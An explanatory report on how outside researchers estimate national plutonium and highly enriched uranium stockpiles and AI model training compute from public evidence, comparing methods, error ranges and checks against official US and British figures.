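# Estimating AI Training Compute and Fissile Material Stockpiles from Public Evidence

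## How outsiders estimate plutonium, enriched uranium and training compute

Nuclear weapons depend on fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In practice this means plutonium chemically separated from used reactor fuel, or highly enriched uranium (HEU), which is at least 20% uranium-235 and usually about 90% in weapons. Most states with nuclear weapons publish little about how much they hold. Similarly, many AI developers keep their models' training compute private. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). In both fields, a few researchers outside the governments and companies concerned estimate the missing figures from public evidence such as satellite images, engineering documents, leaks and specification sheets.

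Three organisations matter most for nuclear material. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published a survey in 1993, and Albright, Berkhout and Walker rewrote nearly all of it for the second edition, *Plutonium and Highly Enriched Uranium 1996* (1997). Albright's Institute for Science and International Security in Washington has since issued country reports. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of arms-control experts that began work in January 2006 with support from Princeton University, updates a set of national estimates. SIPRI prints IPFM's tables as an appendix to its yearbook chapter on nuclear arsenals, most recently Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026).

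Outside estimates are needed because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require states to publish their holdings. States without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which keeps the declarations confidential, and the weapon states do not have to declare theirs. In the mid-1990s Albright and colleagues found no official published collection of international statistics on these materials, and they thought some governments probably did not know their own holdings precisely. IPFM's *Global Fissile Material Report 2010* (2010) argues that publishing an approximate figure can also help to bring out the official one, because officials who favour openness can then tell their colleagues that the country has little to lose by releasing it.

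The main source for AI training compute is Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains a public database of notable models. It tracks compute because models trained with more of it tend to perform better, so a fair comparison between two models needs the training compute of both. Developers sometimes report this figure in a paper, and Epoch AI estimates it when they do not.

### One multiplication

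All of these estimates rest on the same arithmetic:

quantity = capacity × time × share of capacity used × yield

| | Capacity | Time | Share used | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | Reactor's thermal power (MWt) | Days since start-up | Capacity factor | Grams of plutonium per megawatt-day |
| Enriched uranium | Plant's separative work per year | Years of operation | Share of the year, and of the work, that goes to HEU | Kilograms of HEU per unit of separative work |
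| Training compute | Number of chips × peak speed | Length of the run | Utilization | None needed: operations are the quantity sought |

An error in any one factor changes the result by the same proportion. If a reactor ran at twice the power an analyst assumed, it made twice the plutonium the analyst estimated. Errors in the same direction compound, so four factors that are each 20% too high give a product 107% too high. Independent errors partly cancel. To account for this, Albright (2015), in *Israel's Military Plutonium Inventory*, gave each factor a range instead of a single value and used software to combine the ranges into a spread of possible totals.

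Physics usually fixes the yield to within ten or twenty percent, and the calendar limits how long the equipment could have run. Estimates of capacity, and of the share of it that the owner used, are usually less certain because they depend on engineering choices and operating records that outsiders seldom see.

### Plutonium and the Dimona reactor

Plutonium forms in a reactor when uranium-238, the common isotope, absorbs a neutron. The reactor's heat output is a good guide to how much forms, because the fissions that release the heat also release the neutrons. Fissioning about one gram of uranium releases one megawatt-day of heat, which is a megawatt sustained for a day. Each fission releases roughly two and a half neutrons. One has to cause the next fission, some escape or are absorbed by the coolant and structure, and in a reactor that burns natural uranium, a little under one per fission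 is absorbed by uranium-238 and makes plutonium. The working rule for such a reactor is therefore about 0.9 g of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat.

Detailed models give values close to the rule of thumb of about 1 g of plutonium per megawatt-day of reactor heat. Glaser and Miller's *Estimating Plutonium Production at Israel's Dimona Reactor* (2011) gives 0.96 g for natural-uranium fuel that stays in the reactor only briefly, as weapon programmes prefer, and Albright used 0.95 to 0.97 g. The value depends on the fuel's design and enrichment, but it mostly stays between about 0.8 and 1.05 g for the variants proposed for Dimona.

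Dimona is a heavy-water reactor in the Negev Desert that Israel built with French help and started up in December 1963. No international inspectors monitor it, and Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. Published figures for the reactor's power range from 26 to 150 MWt. Over 300 days at full power, the 0.9 g rule gives the following plutonium estimates for that range.

| Thermal power | Plutonium per year | Where the power figure comes from |
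|---|---|---|
| 26 MWt | 7 kg | The specified power, which the IAEA's reactor database still listed in 2021 |
| 40 MWt | 11 kg | Three coolant loops of 13 MWt each, which Dimona's director described to two American visitors in May 1961 |
| 70 MWt | 19 kg | Unnamed US officials, who thought that Israel had raised the power by the 1970s |
| 150 MWt | 41 kg | The British scientist Frank Barnaby's account of what the technician Mordechai Vanunu told him |

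The choice of reactor power alone changes the estimate almost sixfold. The assumption of 300 operating days a year is also generous. Operators have to shut this reactor down to change its fuel, and Albright doubts that it could exceed 75 to 80% of full output over a year with more than about two such shutdowns. Glaser and Miller assume 270 days, which lowers every figure in the table by a tenth.

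Vanunu worked at Dimona from November 1976 to October 1985 and left Israel with notes and about sixty photographs. The London *Sunday Times* based a front-page story on them in October 1986. His notes are detailed, but they give flow rates and concentrations in the underground plant where he worked, which extracts plutonium from the fuel, so analysts have to work backwards from those figures to the reactor.

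Glaser and Miller calculated plutonium output from a flow of 35 litres an hour through one unit of the plant, with each litre carrying 170 to 180 milligrams of plutonium. Running around the clock for 242 days a year, the unit would produce about 36 kg annually, which would require a reactor of about 140 MWt. Ten years later, Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin (2021) used the same notes in *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel’s Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020*, but took the unit's nominal flow of 20.9 litres an hour, which gives 21 kg a year. Both estimates rely on the same witness and transcripts, but they differ by a factor of 1.7, depending on which flow rate the reader treats as normal.

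They preferred the lower rate because producing 35 to 40 kg a year would require more uranium in the core and more power than the original design could plausibly take. Vanunu had counted the small metal "buttons" of plutonium that the plant turned out each week, which points to 40 kg a year. But Israel was upgrading its weapons at the time, and some of those buttons may have held old plutonium being reused in new designs, without Vanunu knowing it. The argument is sensible, but it rests on engineering judgement, and nobody has confirmed it with a record.

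Their reconstruction has three phases, all at 270 full-power days a year:

- From 1964 to about 1970 the reactor ran at 39 MWt on natural uranium, with a yield of 0.98 g per megawatt-day, and made about 10 kg a year.
- From about 1971 to 1976 it ran at 71 MWt on thicker, slightly enriched fuel rods, with a yield of 1.04 g, and made 20 kg a year.
- From about 1977 it ran at 86 MWt, again for 20 kg a year. The yield fell to 0.86 g because the reactor now also made tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the explosive power of warheads.

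The estimate of thicker rods is based on Vanunu's remark that they measured two inches (5.08 cm) across. The American visitors' report of 1961 gave 3.56 cm. The thicker rods would almost exactly double the uranium in the core, which fits the throughput he described. The weak point is cooling, because satellite images from 1971 and 2021 show the same cooling towers. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin simply assume that Israel upgraded the equipment inside them or added another system out of sight.

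IPFM now relies on this reconstruction. Its table for the start of 2025, in Kristensen and Korda, cites the 2021 paper and gives Israel 870 ± 100 kg of plutonium. The paper estimated 830 ± 100 kg for the end of 2020, and adding 10 kg a year for the next four years gives the newer figure.

The basis for the figure of 10 kg a year matters more than the reactor physics. Nothing like Vanunu's evidence exists for the years after 1986. If Israel had kept making 20 kg of plutonium a year, it would have produced 1,070 kg by the end of 2020, 680 kg of it after 1986. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin think it more likely that Israel had enough plutonium at some point and then ran the reactor mainly for tritium, which decays by about 5.5% a year and needs constant replacement. They therefore halve the plutonium rate to 10 kg a year, by their own account arbitrarily, from either 1997 (830 kg in total)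 or 1987 (730 kg). They also write that they cannot pick a most likely scenario or assign definitive error bars, and that ± 100 kg broadly captures the cases they considered.

Albright reached a lower total by a different method. He let the power vary between 40 and 70 MWt, with the higher values more likely, and left out 150 MWt because he judged the evidence for it too weak to use. He set the capacity factor at 60 to 80%, subtracted 2 to 4% for processing losses, and allowed a 50% chance that a suspected nuclear test in the South Atlantic in 1979 had used 3 to 5 kg. His median for the end of 2014 was 660 kg, with 80% of the simulated results within about 115 kg of it and a full range of 400 to 915 kg. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Israeli Military Stocks of Fissile Material As of Late 2003* (2004) had given 580 kg, also with a ceiling of 70 MWt. Glaser and Miller's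 total for 2010 was 800 ± 125 kg. Albright attributed most of the 140 kg difference between his median and their total, enough for 28 weapons at 5 kg each, to their higher maximum power and capacity factor.

These totals differ much less than the power figures do. This is partly because each total covers five decades, and even the analysts who take 140 MWt seriously apply it to only some of them. It is also partly because all of the estimates draw on Vanunu, the 1961 visit and the same unnamed officials, so their agreement adds less confidence than it would if each had its own evidence.

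### Enriched uranium

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235. An enrichment plant, today usually made up of rows of gas centrifuges, separates uranium feed into a product with a higher concentration of uranium-235 and a remainder, called the tails, with a lower one. The separative work unit (SWU) measures the effort this separation takes, and engineers rate a plant by how many SWU it can deliver in a year.

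The amount of work depends on three concentrations: feed, product and tails. A mass balance gives the feed for each kilogram of product:

feed = (product % − tails %) ÷ (feed % − tails %)

For 90% product, natural feed at 0.711% and tails at 0.3%, this is 89.7 ÷ 0.411, or 218 kg of natural uranium, of which 217 kg leave the plant as tails. The standard formula for the work then weights each stream with a value function, V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x)), where x is the fraction of uranium-235:

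SWU = product × V(product) + tails × V(tails) − feed × V(feed)

The three values are 1.758, 5.771 and 4.869, so producing a kilogram of 90% HEU takes 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or about 193 SWU.

An outsider who knows a plant's capacity can divide by 193 and get an annual output. IPFM's table in Kristensen and Korda gives Pakistan's military plant at Kahuta 30,000 to 45,000 SWU a year, which is enough for 155 to 233 kg of 90% HEU. That conversion hides several assumptions, and the same formula shows how much each one matters:

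- *Tails.* An operator who is short of uranium can strip more uranium-235 out of it. With tails at 0.2%, a kilogram of HEU takes only 176 kg of natural uranium but 227 SWU, so the same centrifuges turn out 15% less.
- *Feed.* Most of the work goes into the first few percent. A plant that starts with uranium already enriched to 5%, the level of ordinary power-reactor fuel, needs only about 56 SWU for each kilogram of 90% HEU. An analyst who missed such a supply would underestimate the output by a factor of more than three.
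- *Product.* HEU at 30% takes about 60 SWU per kilogram from natural feed, less than a third of the work for 90%.

Differences in enrichment make national HEU figures harder to compare than they look. IPFM estimates that Pakistan has 5.5 ± 1.6 t of HEU and India has 6.1 ± 2.4 t. But India's HEU is fuel for naval reactors, and IPFM calculates its quantity at 30% enrichment. A kilogram of it represents far less separative work than a kilogram of the HEU Pakistan has made for weapons, and India would need to enrich it further to match that material.

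Plant capacity is the other uncertain input. Commercial enrichers publish theirs because they sell enrichment as a service. For a secret plant, analysts have to multiply the number of centrifuges by an assumed output per machine, and outsiders have not been able to count North Korea's centrifuges. A modest-sized centrifuge hall looks much like any other industrial building, whereas a reactor gives off heat that needs visible cooling. This is one reason estimates of enriched uranium tend to be more uncertain than estimates of plutonium.

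### Training compute

For AI models, Epoch AI uses two main methods and keeps a third for models about which almost nothing is public.

The first works from hardware. Its formula is

training compute = chip-time × peak speed × utilization

Chip-time is the number of chips multiplied by how long they ran. Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for one chip in FLOP/s, operations per second. Utilization is the share of that peak which the training run really achieved. In Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its model database, the worked example is ImageGPT, an image-generating model from 2020. The developer had written that training the large version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, the V100 being a chip made by NVIDIA. Its peak speed is 125 trillion FLOP/s. With utilization at 30% and 86,400 seconds in a day:

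2,500 × 86,400 × (125 × 10¹²) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

The developer supplied only the 2,500 chip-days and the type of chip, and Epoch AI filled in the rest. The 125 trillion figure applies to calculations in a 16-bit number format, but the announcement did not name a format. Epoch AI reasoned that a large company training a model in 2020 would have used 16 bits, since shorter numbers let the chip work faster. For models from before 2019, it usually assumes FP32, a slower 32-bit format. The paper on MedBERT, a medical language model that its developers trained for a week on a single V100, does not report the format or whether training used the chip's fast "tensor cores". Epoch AI estimates that these unknowns could change the result by a factor of four. It is also possible to take the wrong speed from a specification sheet, because the sheets list several for one chip, including some that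 apply only to sparse calculations and are irrelevant to training.

The other assumption is utilization, the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves. A chip almost never reaches its peak, because it waits for data from memory or other chips and because few workloads divide neatly over all of its circuits. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, an earlier guide from Epoch AI, lists published rates of 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3, 39% for Google's GShard, 43 to 52% in a joint effort by NVIDIA, Stanford and Microsoft to raise the rate, and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. The guide recommends 30% for large language models when nothing better is known, and the newer methods page gives 30 to 50% as typical. For ImageGPT, rates of 25% and 56.5% would give 6.8 × 10²¹ and 1.5 × 10²² FLOP. The whole published range changes the estimate by a factor of only a little over two, so utilization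 is a much smaller problem for AI than reactor power is for Dimona.

The second method ignores the chips and counts the operations that the mathematics of training requires. For a language model the usual shortcut is

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it reads. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, when the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many operations, adding four more. Only active parameters are counted because mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parameters, so using the total would overstate their compute.

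Epoch AI demonstrates the method on the original transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Adding up its layers gives 3.1 × 10⁸ operations per token in the forward pass. The developers ran 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens, and multiplying by three to cover the forward and backward passes gives 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The shortcut of multiplying six times the model's roughly 213 million parameters by the number of tokens gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, over a third too high. The excess comes from some 62 million parameters in the tables that turn words into numbers, which the model looks up without doing arithmetic on them. Such tables usually hold a much smaller share of a modern model's parameters, so the shortcut is more accurate.

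When enough information is public, Epoch AI prefers to estimate training compute by counting operations, since this requires no guess about utilization. However, the method needs the parameter count and the amount of training data, which are often the first things a company stops publishing. The choice of units can also double the estimate, because some papers count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, while chip makers count it as two. Epoch AI follows the chip makers. It does not adjust for number format, so it counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one, although the 32-bit operation is more precise.

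The third method estimates compute from how well a model performs. Epoch AI collects scores on many standard tests (benchmarks) for models whose compute is known, and fits an S-shaped curve for each test that relates score to compute. For a model whose compute is unknown, it uses these curves to estimate how much compute a model with the same scores would typically have needed. It checks the fit by leaving out some of the known results and seeing whether the curves still predict them, and combines the estimate with any public information about the developer's chips.

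This method works only if the unknown model turns compute into performance about as efficiently as the models used to fit the curves. Developers keep improving data and training recipes to get more from each operation, so when Epoch AI applied the method to leading language models of 2024, it used only reference models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. If the unknown model is more efficient than its reference group, the method overstates its compute. Researchers studying how compute affects benchmark scores have to exclude these estimates, because they were derived from such scores. Epoch AI labels them in its database for that purpose.

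The three methods have different sources of error, so analysts can use them to check one another. A hardware estimate will be wrong if the analyst has the wrong number of chips or the wrong training duration. An operation count will be wrong if the reported parameters or tokens are wrong, and a benchmark estimate will be wrong if training methods have improved. If two methods agree for the same model, a shared mistake is unlikely. For the most secretive developers, often only one method is possible.

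### What the error ranges mean

Epoch AI gives each entry one of three confidence labels, each with a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. An estimate still counts as Confident if only the utilization is assumed. MedBERT is rated Likely because its format is uncertain. If Epoch AI had to guess both hardware and duration from credible ranges, the entry is usually Speculative, and the top of its interval is nearly a thousand times the bottom. One label covers a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, and reflects whichever is least certain, so the compute figure may be more certain than the label implies.

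IPFM's ranges are about ±11% for Israel's plutonium, ±29% for Pakistan's HEU and ±39% for India's, all much narrower than the range for Epoch AI's best class. But the two sets of ranges are not directly comparable. Epoch AI gives a 90% probability that the true value falls within its range, which a reader could in principle check against true values, while IPFM's tables give no probability. Albright and colleagues wrote in 1997 that their own error margins were "mainly indicative" and had not come from formal statistics, and Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin attached a similar caveat to the Israeli range.

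France shows how far off such a range can be. IPFM lists 25 ± 6 t of French HEU in or available for weapons, but a footnote cites a 2014 analysis that found grounds for a much lower figure, between 6 ± 2 and 10 ± 2 t, which does not overlap with the listed range. The analysis reasoned that France's enrichment plant at Pierrelatte may have run for a much shorter time and with less capacity than earlier analysts had assumed. Capacity and time are the first two factors in the multiplication, and the ± 6 t margin was based on one reading of the plant's history, so it did not cover the other. The ± on a nuclear estimate can fairly be read as covering only the uncertainties the analyst had thought of.

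### A stock and a run

At the start of 2025 the world held about 1,240 t of HEU and 570 t of separated plutonium, according to IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks*. About 1,100 t of the HEU was in weapons or available for them, compared with only about 140 t of the plutonium. The other 430 t of plutonium was mostly left over from civilian programmes. These totals are only partly outside estimates, because Britain, France, Japan, Russia and the United States declare their civilian or surplus plutonium every year, and those declarations account for roughly two thirds of the 570 t. Outside estimates matter most for the military stocks, where one country can account for most of the error. IPFM's range for Russia's HEU alone is ± 120 t.

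A stock of this kind is what remains after decades of production and use, so the analyst adds up what the owner made and then subtracts what has been used or lost, a step that has no counterpart in AI. Processing loses a few percent. Nuclear tests use some, about 100 kg of HEU in Pakistan's case. Reactors burn some, and since the Cold War the United States and Russia have diluted large amounts of weapon uranium into ordinary reactor fuel. IPFM's total for HEU in 2010 was 1,475 ± 125 t, well above the present one. Even an owner that weighs its own material finds a gap between its records and its measurements, known as the inventory difference, so no exact figure exists for a large programme.

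Training a model is a single event that lasts weeks or months, usually on one kind of chip in one or a few places, and nothing has to be subtracted from the total afterwards. This makes the calculation shorter than a stockpile estimate, but more sensitive to a single error. If an analyst gets Dimona's power wrong for 1975, correct figures for other years may dilute the mistake, whereas a wrong chip count affects the estimate for the whole training run. Instead of estimating losses, analysts of AI training must decide which computation to include. Epoch AI counts the operations that trained the final version of a model and records later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model for a particular purpose) separately. Its figure excludes experiments and failed attempts before the final run, although the developer paid for them too. Two honest people can give very different numbers for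 "the compute behind" one model because they include different parts of this work.

A model's training compute is fixed once the run ends, so later evidence can only bring the estimate closer to the true number, while a fissile material stockpile keeps changing. IPFM believes that Dimona is still operating, and it raises its estimate of Israel's plutonium by about 10 kg a year, based on an assumption about tritium that nobody outside the programme has confirmed.

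## American and British stocks: estimates checked against official figures

The United States and Britain have both published accounts of their military plutonium and HEU, and outsiders had estimated both countries' stocks before the accounts appeared. The two countries are the best test of the nuclear method, since nobody can yet check estimates for Russia or China in the same way. The estimates for the United States were fairly close to the official figures. The best estimate of weapon-grade plutonium was 6% too high, and the best estimate of HEU for weapons was 16% too low. The plutonium result is weaker evidence for the method than the small error suggests, because errors at two sites partly cancelled and the estimators did not have to guess the reactors' power.

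### Plutonium from reactor heat

Two groups estimated the American stock in the 1980s. Thomas Cochran and Milton Hoenig of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental organisation, worked with the analyst William Arkin. They estimated the stockpile from open sources, first in *The U.S. Nuclear Stockpile* (Arkin, Cochran and Hoenig, 1982) and later in the second volume of their *Nuclear Weapons Databook*. The other group was at Princeton University. Its September 1985 paper, *Stopping the Production of Fissile Materials for Weapons* (Albright, Levi and von Hippel, 1985), put the American weapon stockpile at about 100 t of plutonium and at least 500 t of weapon-grade uranium. *Quantities of Fissile Materials in US and Soviet Nuclear Weapons Arsenals* (von Hippel, Albright and Levi, 1986) gave the full calculation.

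The Princeton group wanted the figures to study whether the superpowers could verify a treaty banning the production of fissile material for weapons. They needed to know how big a secret programme would have to be to matter, and chose a threshold of 1% of the existing stock per year, or about 1 t of plutonium or 5 t of weapon-grade uranium. An estimate that was wrong by 10 or 20% would still have been accurate enough for this purpose.

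Von Hippel and colleagues estimated plutonium production from reactor heat, using yearly output figures that the US Department of Energy had recently released for its production reactors. The eight original reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, had produced 57.2 million megawatt-days, and those at Savannah River, in South Carolina, had produced 57.5 million by 1983. Von Hippel and colleagues multiplied both totals by 0.86 g of weapon-grade plutonium per megawatt-day, with an uncertainty of 5%, and got 49.2 t for Hanford and 49.4 t for Savannah River.

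They then adjusted the total of 99 t, adding about 1 t each for British plutonium and the blending of different grades. They subtracted 4 ± 4 t for tritium production at Savannah River, 1 ± 1 t for other isotopes, 2 t for processing losses, 3 ± 1 t for nuclear tests and 1 t for miscellaneous uses. This left 90 ± 7 t at the start of 1984. They corrected for tritium because producing it uses neutrons that could otherwise make plutonium. Each gram of tritium a reactor makes reduces its output of weapon-grade plutonium by about 72 g.

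Before the Department released the heat data, the group had estimated plutonium production from the radioactive waste, and they kept this method as a cross-check. Fission produces strontium-90 and caesium-137, and the Department had published how much of both was in the waste tanks at the two sites. About 250 million curies (a unit of radioactivity) remained at Hanford at the start of 1974, and the Department expected about 260 million at Savannah River by 1985. Producing each gram of weapon-grade plutonium should have created 7.5 curies of the two isotopes. After correcting for radioactive decay, the group estimated 43 to 47 t of plutonium for Hanford and 48 to 51 t for Savannah River, close to the estimates from the heat data.

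The agreement shows that the heat records were sound, because the waste indicated about the same number of fissions. However, both methods start from the number of fissions and then assume what absorbed the spare neutrons. If a reactor had used more of them to make tritium than the group assumed, both methods would have overstated its plutonium by about the same amount.

### Uranium from enrichment work

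The HEU estimate started from the total separative work of the three American enrichment plants. The government had published this work year by year, along with the tails concentration, and had disclosed that it enriched all of its weapon uranium between 1944 and 1964. The plants did about 157 million SWU of work in those years. If all of it had gone into making weapon-grade uranium from natural uranium, the plants would have produced about 775 t by the middle of 1964, or 740 t if production had ended six months earlier.

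Von Hippel and colleagues lowered this estimate slightly, to 745 ± 22 t, to allow for a point Cochran's group had raised. Around 1956 the plants needed more natural uranium than the government had bought, and the uranium-235 content of the tails fell that year to 0.163%, the lowest ever. The operators were probably extracting more uranium-235 from old tails, which takes more work per kilogram of product.

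Not all of this work went into weapons, so the group subtracted the other uses, most of which they had to reconstruct from scattered evidence. For naval reactors, they used congressional testimony by Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the naval reactor programme, on how many cores the Navy had bought and how many ships it had refuelled. From this and each ship's engine power, they calculated that a typical early submarine core held about 45 kg of uranium-235. They checked this against a 1959 specification for a core that the United States had considered offering to France, which held 40 kg. They estimated that naval fuel came to 11 t up to 1964, with an uncertainty of 50%.

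They made similar allowances for fuel for the Savannah River reactors, research and civilian power reactors, exports to Britain and France, and just over 700 nuclear tests at about 28 kg each. This left 619 ± 31 t. They then deducted 2 to 3% for process losses and 50 ± 50 t for unidentified HEU that the government might be holding for other purposes. The final figure was 550 ± 60 t in weapons or available for them. They had no evidence for the size of the last deduction, which contributed more to the stated error than everything else combined. Cochran's group made a similar calculation and preferred 500 t.

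### What the governments published

The U.S. Department of Energy published the first comprehensive official account of the American plutonium stock, *Plutonium*, in February 1996. The department reported that the government held 99.5 t on 30 September 1994. Of this, 85.0 t was weapon-grade (less than 7% plutonium-240, an isotope that builds up the longer fuel stays in a reactor), 13.2 t was fuel-grade (7 to 19% plutonium-240), and 1.3 t was reactor-grade.

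The U.S. Department of Energy's *Highly Enriched Uranium* (2001) is dated January 2001, but the government did not release it until 2006. It gives a stock of 740.7 t on 30 September 1996. Of this, 651.6 t was with the Defense Department, at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, or at the Pantex plant in Texas, which assembles and dismantles warheads.

According to Hansard (1995), the official record of Parliament, a British defence minister told the House of Lords in June 1995 that the government did not comment on military stocks. The Strategic Defence Review of 1998 then gave the totals, which Hansard (2002) repeats: 7.6 t of plutonium and 21.9 t of HEU, including the material in warheads and submarine reactor cores. The Ministry of Defence published a history of its plutonium in 2000 and one of its HEU in 2006.

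The outside estimate for Britain comes from the 1997 edition of Albright, Berkhout and Walker's world inventory. It appeared after the American plutonium disclosure and before the British one, so its British figures are still a test of the method. According to the website Nuclear Weapon Archive, they estimated that Britain had made 3.6 t of weapon-grade plutonium. The website calls the calculation quite difficult because Britain drew on many reactors and, before 1969, on spent fuel from civilian ones.

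| Estimate | Estimated (t) | Stated range (t) | Official figure (t) | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US weapon-grade plutonium, Albright and colleagues, 1985 | about 100 | none | 85.0 (1994) | +18% |
| US weapon-grade plutonium, von Hippel and colleagues, 1986 | 90 | 83–97 | 85.0 (1994) | +6% |
| US HEU for weapons, *Nuclear Weapons Databook* | 500 | not given | 651.6 (1996) | −23% |
| US HEU for weapons, von Hippel and colleagues, 1986 | 550 | 490–610 | 651.6 (1996) | −16% |
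| British weapon-grade plutonium, Albright, Berkhout and Walker | 3.6 | not given | 3.5 (1999) | +3% |

None of these comparisons is exactly like for like, and the differences in date and definition are sometimes as large as the misses.

The American plutonium estimate was for the start of 1984, ten years before the official count. Savannah River kept making plutonium until 1988, and would have added about 4 t if its reactors kept producing heat at their average rate since 1969. Between 1982 and 1990 the Department also turned 2.8 t of fuel-grade plutonium into weapon-grade by blending it with purer material, and the Princeton estimate had counted only about 1 t of this. Subtracting the 4 t and the uncounted blended plutonium from the official figure leaves roughly 79 t for the start of 1984. By this rough correction, the estimate was about 14% too high, and the true figure was below its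 range.

For HEU the correction goes the other way. The official 651.6 t includes all HEU at those locations, whatever its enrichment or purpose, while the Princeton figure was for weapon-grade uranium. According to a summary by the History News Network, the whole inventory of 740.7 t contained 620.3 t of uranium-235, an average enrichment of 84%. If the material at Y-12, at Pantex and with the Defense Department had this average, it would be equivalent to about 580 t of weapon-grade uranium, and the error would shrink to 6%. Its real average was probably higher, since most warhead material is there. The official figure may also include some of the 50 t that the Princeton group subtracted for other purposes, because Y-12 stored HEU for reactors as well. Without that deduction, their estimate would have been about 600 t.

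How closely the British estimate matches depends on which official figure is used. In 1998 the Ministry placed about 4.1 t of plutonium under international safeguards as surplus, which left the 3.5 t in the defence stockpile that the table uses. Against the full 7.6 t, the estimate would be 53% too low. The 3.5 t figure is the fairer comparison because Albright, Berkhout and Walker were estimating only weapon-grade plutonium. However, they were estimating production, which should exceed the stock by whatever Britain had used in tests or lost. The estimate is within 3% of the 3.5 t figure, which is closer than the method can reliably achieve.

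### Errors that cancelled

The American account breaks production down by site, so readers can see where the plutonium estimate went wrong. The Department's chapter *Plutonium Acquisitions* lists 67.4 t for Hanford, of which 54.5 t was weapon-grade, and 36.1 t for Savannah River.

| | 1986 estimate (t) | Official figure (t) | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon-grade plutonium made at Hanford | 49.2 | 54.5 | −10% |
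| Plutonium made at Savannah River, after allowing for tritium and other isotopes | 44.4 | 36.1 | +23% |
| Used in nuclear tests and in war | 3 ± 1 | 3.4 | −12% |
| Lost in processing | 2 | 3.4 in waste, 2.8 unaccounted for | −68% |

The Princeton group's estimate for Hanford was close to the official 54.5 t. Part of the gap comes from a ninth reactor, whose weapon-grade plutonium is included in the official figure. The group left it out because the reactor had mostly made fuel-grade material.

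The estimate for Savannah River was much further off. Its reactors produced at least 57.5 million megawatt-days of heat and 36.1 t of plutonium, so the real yield was no more than 0.63 g per megawatt-day, compared with the 0.86 g used in the calculation. The most likely reason is tritium production. Cochran's group had estimated that dedicated tritium runs made up to 115 kg by the end of 1983, which would have reduced plutonium output by 8 t, but the actual shortfall was at least 13 t. The Department lists tritium alongside plutonium as a main product of the site, and names eight other isotopes that it made there. The yield would also have been lower if the heavy-water reactors captured neutrons less efficiently than the group assumed, and the published figures do not separate the two effects.

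The estimate of Israel's plutonium production after 1986 depends on a guess about how much of Dimona's capacity went to tritium. Savannah River shows that this share can be large. Even when analysts know a reactor's heat output almost exactly, it can yield a quarter less plutonium than they expect because its owner used some of its capacity to make something else.

The combined estimate for the two sites was 93.6 t, 3% above the official 90.6 t. The underestimate at Hanford offset most of the overestimate at Savannah River. The group also underestimated losses, allowing 2 t where the Department attributes more than 6 t to waste and accounting gaps. The official figure for nuclear tests was well within the estimated range, although that estimate had seemed the roughest because it assumed that each test used about as much plutonium as an average warhead.

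The stated error of ± 7 t is the square root of the sum of the squares of the individual uncertainties. This method is correct when the errors are independent and each range reflects the real uncertainty. The range allowed for tritium, 4 ± 4 t, did not include the actual figure, so the combined range was also too narrow.

The published figures show no comparable hidden error in the HEU estimate, though one could easily have arisen. The Department gives total American production as 1,045.4 t, but 194.6 t of this went back into the enrichment plants as feed, sometimes at a different site, for further enrichment. Anyone who added up the output of each plant would count almost a fifth of the material twice. The Princeton group avoided this problem by counting separative work, because uranium fed back into a plant uses only the additional work needed to enrich it further.

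### How independent the estimates were

In the American case, officials had already released information on how hard the government ran its equipment, which outsiders usually have to guess. The director of the Department's Office of Nuclear Materials Production sent Cochran the yearly heat output of the Hanford reactors in a letter. The Savannah River data came from congressional hearings and a site report on radioactive releases. The figures for separative work, tails and uranium purchases were government statistics.

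The Department's later account shows what would have happened without this help. Four of the first Hanford reactors were designed for 250 MWt each but were running at more than 2,000 by the early 1960s. The eight reactors had a combined design power of 5,650 MWt and reached about 21,000 MWt, even after the Atomic Energy Commission capped the two largest. Savannah River's five reactors went from less than 500 MWt each to about 2,500. An analyst who had known only the original specifications would have produced an estimate too low by a factor of about four. The same problem produces the range of 26 to 150 MWt for Dimona, and the American test does not address it.

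Heat data also gave the capacity factor. The eight Hanford reactors produced 4.9 million megawatt-days of heat in 1963, the year of their highest output. This is 64% of what they could have produced by running all year at the power levels above. Although the plant was under pressure to make as much plutonium as possible and had no electricity to sell, it was idle or running below its limit for over a third of the time. Albright's 60 to 80% for Dimona therefore looks reasonable.

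The two American groups were not independent of each other either. The Princeton calculation takes its tails figures, its Hanford output for the 1940s and its tritium estimate from a draft of the *Databook*. The 1985 article correctly reported that Cochran and Hoenig had reached similar conclusions, but they had worked from the same documents. Their agreement could rule out arithmetical errors but could not confirm the shared assumption about tritium.

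The official figures came largely, but not completely, from a different source than the outside estimates. The U.S. Department of Energy took almost all of its data from the national accounting system for nuclear materials, which tracks each transfer between sites and which the estimators could not access. But the system was automated only in 1969, and the Department acknowledges that many earlier records survive only in summary. The notes to the production tables also list an adjustment for the difference from theoretical calculations of plutonium produced. Part of the official production figure therefore came from the same kind of reactor calculation that outsiders make, with better inputs.

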